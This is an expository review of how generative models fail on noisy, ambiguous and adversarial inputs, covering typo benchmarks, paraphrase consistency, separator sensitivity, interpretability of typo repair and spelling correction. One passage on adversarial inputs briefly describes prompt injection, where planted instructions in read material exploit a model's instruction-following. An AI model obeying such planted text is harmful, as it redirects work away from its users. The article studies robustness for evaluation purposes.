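# Robustness of generative models to noisy, ambiguous and adversarial inputs: how it fails, and how it is tested, debugged and verified

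## What it means for a generative model to be robust

A generative model learns patterns from a large body of data and uses them to produce new content in response to an input. Language models write text, image generators make pictures from descriptions, and speech recognisers transcribe recordings. A generative model is robust if it keeps giving acceptable outputs when the input contains misspellings, unusual wording, gaps or deliberate manipulation. High accuracy on clean test questions does not guarantee robustness, because real users type in a hurry, phrase the same request in many ways and leave things out, and a few try to make the model fail.

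In its guidance *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US standards agency NIST uses a definition from an international technical specification, under which a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". This definition is sound, but it doesn't specify which circumstances count or how to measure performance. In *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) argue that the lack of a standard definition makes studies hard to compare. Their working definition includes typing errors, paraphrase, missing information, shifts in the data and attacks. No single number could measure robustness to all of these. A claim that a model is robust is meaningful only if it specifies the changes to the input and the outputs that count as acceptable.

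### From text to an answer

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. A program called a tokeniser cuts the input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so that "robustness" might become "robust" and "ness", while a misspelt word may fall apart into several unfamiliar pieces. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers. One run of the network, known as a forward pass, gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a score $s_v$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

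$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{s_u/T}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when it is high and concentrates them on the most probable tokens when it is low. The software samples a token (draws one at random according to these probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end. Under the main alternative, deterministic decoding, the software always takes the most probable token. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, formally separates the model, which maps a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution, from the decoding rule, which is needed to turn that distribution into a definite answer.

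Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.55 and "Sydney" 0.40. Sampling will produce "Sydney" in about four runs out of ten, while deterministic decoding will never produce it. Now suppose that a slight rewording of the prompt changes the probabilities to 0.47 and 0.48. Deterministic decoding will now produce "Sydney" every time, although each probability moved by only eight points. Later tokens also depend on earlier ones, so an early error in a long chain of reasoning can carry through to the end.

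Image generators and speech recognisers differ in ways that matter for testing. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it over many steps, with the text prompt steering each step. Most of the randomness comes from the starting noise, and no single picture is the correct output. For a speech recogniser, there is usually one correct transcript. Its input is a sound wave, represented as a long list of numbers, and anyone can alter those numbers by amounts too small to hear. Text can't be altered so slightly, because the smallest possible change is a whole character.

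### Noise, ambiguity and adversarial selection

Difficult inputs come in at least three sorts, and they call for different behaviour. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a convenient way to tell noise from ambiguity. They treat the ideal distribution over answers $y$ as a mixture over the possible readings $r$ of the input, with each reading weighted by its probability:

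$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid r, x)$$

Noise leaves the intended meaning recoverable. For example, "Wat time dose the last trian leave" contains three spelling errors but can still be read only one way. In the notation above, the noisy text $x'$ has nearly the same distribution over readings as the clean text $x$, which is how Hiremath and Hiremath define a meaning-preserving change. The right response to $x'$ is the same as the right response to $x$.

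An ambiguous request has more than one plausible meaning, and correcting its spelling doesn't settle which one is intended. If a user has two meetings on Friday and writes "Move my Friday meeting to Monday", both readings have substantial probability. Hiremath and Hiremath describe the spread of probability across readings by its entropy, $-\sum_r p(r \mid x)\log p(r \mid x)$, which is zero for a single certain reading and about 0.69 for two equally likely ones. Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so the formula is more useful for explaining ambiguity than for measuring it. It helps explain the failure they call ambiguity collapse, in which a model gives one confident answer to a request with several readings. Asking a clarifying question is often better, so a test that rewards firm, unchanging answers will penalise good behaviour on ambiguous requests.

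An adversarial input is one that somebody selected because it causes a failure. The same typo could come from a careless typist or from a program that tried ten thousand typos and kept the one that worked, and only the second is adversarial. If one variant in ten thousand causes a failure, ordinary users will almost never encounter it, but a patient attacker will find it. An adversarial change doesn't have to be small. Prompt injection, in which an adversary plants instructions in the material that a model reads, exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions, as Maloyan points out. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, measured only benign corruptions because searching for adversarial ones would take too many queries. This was reasonable, but such scores provide little information about how a model will perform against attackers.

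### The average case and the worst case

To turn any of this into a measurement, a tester has to fix a perturbation set, meaning all the changed versions of an input that the test allows. Maloyan defines it by a distance $d$ and a budget $\varepsilon$:

$$S(x) = \{x' : d(x, x') \le \varepsilon\}$$

Measured robustness depends heavily on how the distance between two texts is defined. One option is to count the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. But inserting the word "not" is a single edit that reverses the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may take twenty edits. Another option is to compare numerical summaries of meaning that a second model computes, but Maloyan warns that the robustness estimate then depends on which second model the tester picked.

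Let $\ell(x')$ be 1 if the model's answer to $x'$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $D$ be a probability distribution over the perturbation set. The average-case and worst-case losses for the input $x$ are

$$L_{\text{avg}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\,[\ell(x')], \qquad L_{\text{worst}}(x) = \max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(x')$$

Accuracy is one minus the loss, and a benchmark score is the average accuracy over many questions. Unlike the maximum loss, the expected loss depends on how often each variant occurs. One bad variant among a million sets the maximum to 1 but raises a uniform average by only a millionth.

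Specialists disagree about whether to prefer the expectation or the maximum. Hiremath and Hiremath base their sensitivity score on the expectation because it describes typical use and a tester can estimate it by sampling. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, use the maximum over perturbations in their definition. The expectation is useful for a service whose users merely type badly, but nearly irrelevant for one that faces attackers. The maximum is hard to find because there can be so many possible perturbations. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), the permitted word swaps give the median film review $10^{31}$ possible versions, and the largest count is $10^{271}$. A tester who tries a sample of variants learns only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst variant in the sample.

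Even with a handful of variants, a model's average accuracy can differ widely from the share of questions it gets right in every variant. Suppose a test has ten variants of each question and a model answers 90% of all variants correctly. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten variants of a question right is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If all the errors fall on a tenth of the questions, which the model gets wrong in every variant, it gets the other 90% of questions right in every variant. If it misses exactly one variant of every question, it gets no question right in every variant.

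Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They used a language model to paraphrase school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a standard test set, discarded paraphrases that failed automatic checks for equal meaning, and kept about eight per problem. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long overtaken, was right on 89.7% of wordings on average but got only 70.0% of the problems right in every wording. If its errors were independent, that second figure would have been about 35 to 40%. Its errors therefore cluster on particular problems, though far from completely.

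The 70% may well be too harsh. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of a sample of the GSM8K pairs. If the other 7.6% are faulty paraphrases spread randomly across the problems, about half of the problems contain at least one, and an all-or-nothing score can count a flaw in the test as the model's failure. A stricter filter raised the agreement to about 97.7%, and Faghih and colleagues still found a substantial gap between the best and worst wordings. The gap is therefore real, but its exact size depends on the quality of the paraphrases.

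The questions in *ASyMOB* (2025), a benchmark with 35,368 variants of 100 seed problems in symbolic mathematics, are also partially clustered. Adjusted for question difficulty and model strength, the variants carried about as much information as 1,440 independent questions, so a confidence interval that treats them all as independent would be too narrow.

### Correctness, consistency and chance

A model that answers "42" to everything is perfectly consistent and nearly always wrong. Consistency is the degree to which a model gives equivalent answers to equivalent inputs, and it involves no reference to the truth. Faghih and colleagues measure its absence as the probability that two randomly drawn paraphrases of a question receive different labels:

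$$1 - \sum_l P_l^2$$

where $P_l$ is the share of paraphrases with label $l$. Nine right answers and one wrong one give $1 - (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18$. If a question has one correct answer, a model that is right on every variant must also be consistent. The reverse does not hold.

A model's accuracy can stay the same when questions are rephrased, even if many of its individual answers change. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Faghih and colleagues found that a small open model, Qwen-3 1.7B, scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and by majority vote over paraphrases. But it failed about a third of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and correctly answered an equal number that it had originally failed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores robustness to rephrasing as accuracy on paraphrases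 divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1, so the Qwen model would get a perfect score despite these changes.

Vocabulary is a nuisance here. Rabanser and colleagues reserve "consistency" for repeated runs of one identical task and use "robustness" for rephrasing, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) follows them. Faghih and colleagues use "consistency" for agreement across wordings. Whatever the labels, sensitivity to the input and variation from sampling are separate things, and a test that changes the wording and samples afresh each time mixes them up. Let $p(x')$ be the probability that a sampled answer to the variant $x'$ is correct, and $\bar p$ its average over variants. Then the total variance of the outcome splits exactly:

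$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x')(1-p(x'))\,] + \mathrm{Var}\,[\,p(x')\,]$$

The expectation on the right measures chance, and the variance measures sensitivity to the input. A model that is right nine times in ten on every wording has a total variance of 0.09, all of it from chance. A model that is always right on nine wordings and always wrong on the tenth has the same total, all of it from sensitivity. Repeating the question and taking the most common answer largely corrects the first model's errors but doesn't help the second. Rabanser and colleagues similarly object to accuracy as the sole measure of an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, because it cannot distinguish predictable failure on particular tasks from random failure at the same rate.

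Testers can remove chance variation from a model's answers or measure it. Faghih and colleagues removed it with deterministic decoding. This works only approximately because, as *CAT* (2025) notes, the software that runs a model can itself produce different answers to an identical prompt. *DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured chance variation by repeating identical questions. It also used 501 visual mathematics questions written as small programs to generate ten versions of each, with new numbers, graphs or shapes. GPT-4o, now a very old model, answered 63.7% of versions correctly but got all ten versions right on only 34.7% of questions. Its repeated answers matched its first answer 94.1% of the time, so chance explains little of the gap between those two scores. On 21.8% of the questions, it could solve some versions but failed others at every repetition. Because the correct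 answer changes between versions, the benchmark tests whether a model stays correct under variation, not whether it gives equivalent answers to equivalent inputs.

### When two answers count as the same

All of these measures assume that somebody can decide whether an answer is right, or whether two answers agree. This is fairly easy in arithmetic, where Faghih and colleagues convert forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 to a common one. It is much harder in open-ended text. "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children" contradict each other despite sharing almost every word. "Doors open at nine" and "The museum opens at 9, except on Mondays" have few words in common but agree unless the visit is on a Monday. Small differences also add up, so each of ten summaries can match its neighbour while the first and last contradict each other. In creative writing, the user may want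 varied answers.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a finding. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models' consistency on identical tasks with their accuracy. On hard tasks, under a fuzzy text-matching rule, three of the four appeared to be less accurate when they were more consistent. This pattern disappeared for all three when answers were scored by their word overlap with the reference. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* avoided the difficulty by limiting its tests of this kind to classification, question answering and information retrieval, because there was no uniform way to specify how the reference text should change in long-form writing. Another option is to drop the reference answer and check a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the outputs for related inputs should be related.

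A specification consists of a perturbation set and a rule for acceptable outputs. Testing checks the model against the specification on selected inputs, so it can reveal failures but cannot rule them out on other inputs. Debugging traces a known failure to its cause in the input, the network, the training data or the surrounding software. Verification proves mathematically that the specification holds for every input it covers.

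## Spelling mistakes and other character noise

Typing errors are the easiest kind of noise to specify. A tester changes one letter in a chosen share of the words. A competent reader will nearly always give the same answer as before, but language models often give a different one, and the problem starts in the tokeniser.

### One misspelt word in the network

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". The tokeniser treats "young" as a single token but splits the misspelling "youneg" into "you" and "neg", neither of which relates to age. The network therefore has to recover the meaning from the surrounding tokens.

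It does so partly through attention. In each layer of the network, token $i$ takes in information from itself and from the tokens before it, with a weight on token $j$ of

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the network computes from the two tokens. The weights for each token add up to 1, so attention to "neg" comes at the expense of the rest of the sentence. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, measure the share of attention that goes to damaged tokens and call its growth "attention diversion". In one of their examples, keyboard errors lengthened an arithmetic problem from 48 tokens to 63. The fragments took 67% of the attention in four middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the model answered 4, a number copied from the question, instead of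 14.

The size of the effect varies between models. When swapped letters damaged 30% of the words, the fragments received 53% of all attention in Qwen3.5-9B but only 17% in Llama-3.1-8B.

### What typos cost

Zhu and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used three perturbations. Keyboard errors replace a character with its neighbour on the keyboard, swaps exchange two adjacent characters, and filler adds phrases such as "um" or "you know". The rate is the share of words affected, and it ran from 5% to 30%. Besides GSM8K, the benchmarks were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a text). Each score averages three random draws of 1,000 questions, with deterministic decoding. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B at a rate of 10% was:

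| Benchmark | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.878 | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.870 |
| PIQA | 0.892 | 0.725 | 0.721 | 0.884 |
| HellaSwag | 0.863 | 0.693 | 0.708 | 0.873 |
| GSM8K | 0.845 | 0.706 | 0.569 | 0.840 |

Filler made almost no difference at every rate tested, so a slightly longer prompt does little harm by itself. At a rate of 30%, both kinds of typo reduced average accuracy across the four models and four benchmarks from 0.74 to below 0.40. Larger models handle the milder errors better. On GSM8K, Llama-3.3-70B lost about one point to keyboard errors and 13 to swaps.

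The same team ran GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, with its reasoning mode off and on. Accuracy on clean inputs was nearly identical, at 0.908 with reasoning off and 0.905 with it on. Keyboard errors lowered accuracy by 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 with it on, and swaps lowered it by 5.0 and 8.7. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, perhaps by carrying an early misreading through more steps.

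This evidence is suggestive at best. Each benchmark contributed only 100 questions, and if the four average scores are independent, the extra keyboard loss is about one and a half times its standard error. The pattern also reverses on PIQA, where keyboard errors lowered the score by 16 points without reasoning and by 8 with it. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, provides some support, since it found reasoning models less robust than others in most scenarios. But that benchmark covers noise from users and tools in general, and evidence from another kind of character noise, described below, suggests the opposite.

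### Does fragmentation cause the errors?

A typo changes a word's letters, splits the word into smaller tokens and lengthens the prompt. To separate the effect of this fragmentation from that of added length, Zhu and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on 500 GSM8K problems and compared typos with neutral padding that added the same number of tokens. Accuracy was 0.694 on clean text, 0.662 with padding and 0.642 with keyboard errors. They attributed the two-point gap between padding and keyboard errors to fragmentation.

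Their own figures for swapped letters contradict this reading. Swaps broke up the text as much as keyboard errors did, yet accuracy was 0.682, higher than with harmless padding. The two-point gap is ten questions out of 500, well within chance. A larger problem is that results varied widely between supposedly identical conditions. In the main experiment, with the same model, benchmark and nominal rate, keyboard errors lowered accuracy by 18 points and swaps by 28, compared with 5 and 1 here. In a further run on 100 problems, keyboard errors lowered it by 38. These differences are much larger than the effect that the control was meant to isolate.

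Zhu and colleagues instead base the general claim on a regression over 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly. A one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 1.93, or by 2.84 after adjustment for the number of added tokens. But the data pool all four typo rates, and neither version of the regression adjusts for the rate. Questions with more fragments also have more misspelt words, so the regression can't show which of the two causes the wrong answers.

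A cleaner test changes only how the tokeniser splits the text, not the text itself. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) fed GSM8K problems to models one character per token, the most extreme fragmentation possible for English. Accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B, but from 82.8% to 69.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 58.9% to 24.0% for Qwen3-0.6B. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) also found that the performance of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters generally declines as the pieces get finer. Fragmentation is therefore harmful in itself, mostly to small models. However, splitting every word lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 13 points, while swapping letters in a tenth of the words lowered it by 28 in the main experiment of Zhu and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but it suggests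 that much of the harm from misspellings comes from the altered letters rather than from fragmentation.

Zhu and colleagues also found that character confusions typical of text-scanning software broke up words more than swaps did, yet lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score on 100 GSM8K problems by only 2 to 4 points, compared with 16 for swaps. They therefore call fragmentation necessary but not sufficient, and suggest that scanning errors produce pieces that were common in the model's training data.

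### Restoring attention and content

If attention diversion is the problem, correcting the attention should help. Zhu and colleagues tried this on 100 GSM8K problems with swapped letters. They ran each model on the clean problem and saved two things, the attention scores and the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network). They then ran the damaged problem and substituted the clean attention scores, the clean embeddings, or both. Since the two versions differ in length, a program matched each position in the damaged text to one in the clean text. Success is the share of lost accuracy that the substitution recovers:

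$$R = \frac{A_{\text{restored}} - A_{\text{damaged}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{damaged}}}$$

A negative value means that the substitution made things worse. The table gives $R$ as a percentage, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Points lost to swaps | Clean attention only | Clean content only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 34 | −41 (−88 to −8) | 56 (24 to 88) | 71 (41 to 103) |
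| Mistral | 24 | −25 (−87 to 10) | 25 (−8 to 56) | 54 (17 to 94) |
| Gemma | 22 | −59 (−164 to −3) | −27 (−100 to 15) | 45 (9 to 79) |
| Qwen | 14 | −164 (−625 to −64) | 21 (−100 to 83) | −50 (−300 to 18) |

Restoring clean attention while leaving the content damaged hurt performance in three of the four models. The proposed explanation is that attention helps only when the content is intact, because directing the model to a corrupted number retrieves the wrong number. In all four models, restoring both attention and content did better than the sum of their separate effects would predict, and the intervals for this interaction exclude zero. In an earlier experiment consistent with this explanation, suppressing attention to the most unusual-looking tokens lowered GSM8K accuracy by up to 31 points, presumably because the model needs these fragments to work out the intended words.

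These results count against the simple explanation that fragments merely distract the model. They are weaker evidence about how much attention matters once the content is right. In Llama, adding clean attention to clean content rescued about five more problems out of 100, and the two intervals overlap almost entirely. The procedure is also rough. Supplying the clean tokens necessarily restores full accuracy, but restoring attention and embeddings recovered at most 71% of the loss and left Qwen less accurate than before. Some of the harm in the attention-only column may therefore come from applying attention scores computed for one sentence to another of a different length.

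### Damage to numbers

Which text a typo damages matters more than how much attention the typo draws. Among GSM8K problems with swapped letters, Zhu and colleagues found that a previously correct answer became wrong 77% of the time if a swap hit a number and 33% of the time if it did not. After they accounted for this, neither attention diversion nor the share of damaged tokens predicted failure. They then added irrelevant sentences to problems and damaged either those or the relevant text, keeping the length equal. Damage to the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for damage to the irrelevant text. The interval for the difference was 12 to 25 points.

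Some of these failures reflect a changed problem rather than a lack of robustness. If a swap turns 48 into 84, the result is a valid arithmetic problem with a different answer, and no reader could recover the original. The swap does not preserve meaning as defined earlier, yet a correct solution to the new problem is still scored as wrong. This may also explain why swaps hurt Qwen3.5-9B much more than keyboard errors did on GSM8K but not on the other three benchmarks. The 28-point loss on GSM8K therefore probably overstates the model's difficulty with misspellings, though the losses on the other benchmarks show that the difficulty exists.

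Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, avoided this problem by leaving numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or words. Their program, MulTypo, imitates typing errors on each language's own keyboard. It simulates hitting neighbouring keys and missing keys, and it swaps letters only if they are typed with different hands. With typos in 10% of words, the largest Gemma model they tested lost 3.7% of its average score and the largest Qwen model lost 5.7%. These averages include translation and other non-arithmetic tasks, so they are not directly comparable with the GSM8K figures.

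Models also seem to handle realistic errors better than random ones. On school arithmetic with a typo rate of 70%, Gemma 3 4B scored 38.8% with MulTypo's errors and 12.0% with errors generated without regard to keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because training data already contains many ordinary typos. Misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history are also realistic, yet they lowered the score to 16.4%. However, that collection also includes edits that change the meaning.

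### Other languages, and legal questions

In the MulTypo tests, the effect of typos varied widely across the 12 languages. At a typo rate of 10%, Gemma models lost nothing in English but 11.9% of their score in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali. Qwen models lost 4.7% in Russian and 17.5% in Bengali. Models were generally most robust in languages with plentiful training data and the Latin alphabet, although Gemma's result in Russian shows that plentiful data alone is not enough. The tokeniser may explain part of the difference, since *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports uneven robustness even when the text is unchanged and only its division into tokens differs.

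Most people type Japanese by entering Latin letters, which software converts into Japanese characters, so a single slip can replace a whole word. Typing "sanak" for "sanka" (participation) yields a meaningless string. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) tested eleven models on 384 multiple-choice questions. Swapped keystrokes lowered average accuracy from 60.9% to 56.2%, and wrong keystrokes lowered it to 54.2%. Choosing the wrong word with the right pronunciation lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, even though it could turn "currently" into "original sin". This was partly because the rest of the question usually made the answer clear. The program that inserted the errors could also make this one only where a question contained a word from a fixed list, so many questions probably changed little or not at all.

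Zhu and colleagues report that "keyboard" errors in Chinese text lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score on school mathematics by 30 points. However, they made these errors by replacing characters with neighbours in the Unicode character table, and people who type Chinese phonetically don't make such mistakes. The result is therefore better evidence about random corruption than about typing errors.

There is even less evidence about legal questions from the public. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) is about people who go to court without a lawyer, but its test used 100 questions from law school exams, with a random typo in every second, third or fourth word. Three small OpenAI models, all now old, generally became less accurate, though more typos did not always mean lower accuracy. The models' ranking also changed, but with only 100 questions, models with similar scores can easily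 swap ranks by chance. Court officials also complain that laypeople's filings omit or bury facts, and random typos do not imitate those problems.

### How models reconstruct damaged text

Models answer most misspelt questions correctly, so something in them must correct for the errors. Tsuji and colleagues looked for individual neurons, the small computing units inside each layer, that respond specifically to typos. They compared each neuron's average activation on misspelt text with its activation on clean text and on correctly spelt text split into the same number of tokens. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that were most active on misspelt text relative to the other two lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 86% to 73% on misspelt definitions and from 100% to 84% on clean ones. These neurons therefore evidently help process language in general, including misspellings.

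Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, traced the repair through the layers by copying parts of the model's internal state from a run on clean input into a run on damaged input. In early layers, copying made the most difference at the damaged words. In later layers it mattered mainly at intact words, and by the final layers almost only at the position where the model predicts the next token. Small networks trained only on clean number sequences showed the same progression, so a model can acquire some ability to repair its input without training on noisy input.

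A model can also repair noisy input explicitly, by rewriting it before answering. Zhuo and colleagues placed an invisible character after every visible one in GSM8K problems. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 43.4%. In 67% of its responses, it first wrote out the problem in clean text. It solved 93% of problems when the restatement was correct, compared with 28% when it was faulty and 33% when there was none. Easy problems may be easier to restate, which could explain the gap, but the effects of changing the prompt support the view that correct restatement helps. Telling the model to remove the meaningless characters raised accuracy to 66.0%, and showing it one worked example raised it to 78.8%. Llama-3.1-70B almost never restated a problem unprompted and scored 10.0%, but one example raised its accuracy to 50.8%.

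Here, reasoning mode raised Qwen3-30B from 43.4% to 57.5% without any instruction, the opposite of the GPT-5.4 result. The results probably differ because the noise did. Invisible characters leave every original letter in place and in order, so a model can recover the whole problem by writing it out. A swap inside a number loses the original value, which further reasoning can't restore. The small GPT-5.4 sample may explain the rest of the difference.

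### What repair recovers

The obvious remedy is to correct the spelling before the text reaches the model. Zhu and colleagues tried an ordinary spellchecker with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions per condition. With keyboard errors, it gained three correct answers on BoolQ and two on GSM8K. With swapped characters, it lost one on BoolQ and four on GSM8K, partly because the result can resemble the wrong dictionary entry. These changes are small enough to be consistent with no effect.

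Asking the model to repair the question itself recovered half of the loss from keyboard errors on GSM8K but none of the loss from swaps. On BoolQ, it cut accuracy from 73% to 13%. The authors attribute this drop to rewrites that altered facts in the passage. But guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer. Rewriting by a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, avoided this drop. It recovered all of the loss from keyboard errors on BoolQ but none in the other three conditions.

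Zhu and colleagues also built a corrector that looks for rare words, improbable tokens and words split into tokens in unusual ways. It found damaged words fairly reliably and restored 67 to 70% of them, but correction did not significantly improve accuracy in any of eight combinations of model and benchmark. A confident wrong correction can do more harm than a visible typo, and a corrupted number is hard to detect because it looks like any other number. A corrector would have an even harder task against attackers who choose the most damaging typos.

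Training on noisy text gives mixed results. Garg and Beck further trained a small network on number sequences with half of the entries corrupted. The corruption rate at which it still got half its answers right rose from 40% to 90%, while its accuracy on clean sequences fell only from 0.999 to 0.997. Training with 90% corruption cut clean accuracy to 0.600. Llama-3-8B also benefited from training on corrupted text, most clearly on factual questions, but no single level of corruption worked best in all cases. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) found very little benefit on GSM8K. When all the test instructions were perturbed, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 45.1% after training on perturbed instructions and 44.6% after training on clean ones.

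Where repair fails, a system may still be able to recognise risky inputs. Garg and Beck trained a simple classifier on the output of a model's first layer, before the model produced an answer. Given one input that would fail and one that would succeed, the classifier ranked the failure as riskier 78% of the time. Flagging the riskiest tenth of inputs caught between 16% and 33% of all failures, depending on the model. *DisCal* (2026) instead uses the spread of a model's answers to estimate how likely each is to be right, and reduced the error in such estimates by up to 39% on noisy mathematics problems. A system could use either method to decide when to ask the user to retype the question, which is the only sure way to recover a mistyped number.

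## Wording, layout and irrelevant text

Rewording a question, changing its layout or adding an irrelevant sentence can change a model's answer, even when every word is spelled correctly. The table gives five forms of one arithmetic question, and the correct answer to each is 7.

| Change | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| None | A baker makes 12 loaves and sells 5. How many are left? |
| Paraphrase | A baker who has made 12 loaves sells 5 of them. How many remain? |
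| Layout | QUESTION >> A baker makes 12 loaves and sells 5. How many are left? >> ANSWER |
| Answer format | A baker makes 12 loaves and sells 5. How many are left? Reply with the number alone, in curly brackets. |
| Irrelevant sentence | A baker makes 12 loaves and sells 5. Her oven is 9 years old. How many are left? |

Testers often put a few solved questions before the real one to show the model what kind of answer they expect. They can also vary the order of these examples or the character that separates them.

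### Synonyms and sentence structure

A tester who doesn't know the right answer to a question can still paraphrase it and check whether the model's answers agree. When the right answer is known, paraphrases show how much accuracy depends on wording. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on questions that another language model had rewritten, either by replacing words with synonyms or by keeping the words and rearranging the sentence, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and rearrangement by 1.6. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of language.

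One of their own examples casts doubt on this. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The synonym version changes the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The original phrase is the name of Maslow's theory, so a student who had learned the name would lose a clue too. On SQuAD, a reading test in which the model copies its answer from a passage, the rewriter had to leave the answer text unchanged. There, synonyms lowered a word-overlap score by 3.4 points, only slightly more than the 2.7 points lost to rearrangement. The tasks differ in other ways, but much of the 7.7-point loss may come from lost meaning.

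Larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones on MMLU, but less on SQuAD and on a test of clinical advice. Lost meaning might also explain this difference, because removing the term "hierarchy of needs" can only lower the accuracy of a model that knows it. The smallest models also had little accuracy to lose on MMLU. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about as well as random guessing among four options.

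### Separators and the order of examples

Much of the concern about layout comes from FormatSpread, a method that Sclar and colleagues published in 2024. It compares layouts of the same prompt that differ only in details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and measures the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The largest gap they found was 76 points, on one task, so this figure should not be read as the usual size of the effect.

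In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating worked examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. A tester could put any of the models at the top of the ranking by choosing the separator. Greater size did not reduce the gap, which on a test of common-sense questions was 29.1 points for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 40 for the one with 70 billion.

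GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU varied even more, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". But its average over all separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Based on these figures, the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, so switching between most separators changed accuracy by far less than 46 points.

A good separator may help the model find the parts of the examples it needs. In a dictionary lookup task, Su and colleagues found that better separators increased the model's attention to the key tokens. Telling the model which separator the prompt used raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

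The order of the examples can also affect accuracy. Earlier work that Su and colleagues review found large swings from reordering alone, and the best order for one model was often not the best for another. One cause is recency bias, a tendency to favour answers that appeared in the last few examples. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes a correction for such biases. The tester replaces the question with "N/A", records which answers the model still favours, and adjusts the model's probabilities to cancel that preference. Order seems to matter much less when the prompt contains hundreds of examples.

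### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

All these accuracy figures depend on software recognising a right answer however the model expresses it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring causes much of the apparent sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method they examined compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, without reading its reply. For open-ended questions, conventional software looks for an answer in a fixed form or counts the words that the reply shares with a reference answer.

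On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under the conventional method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model read the replies instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

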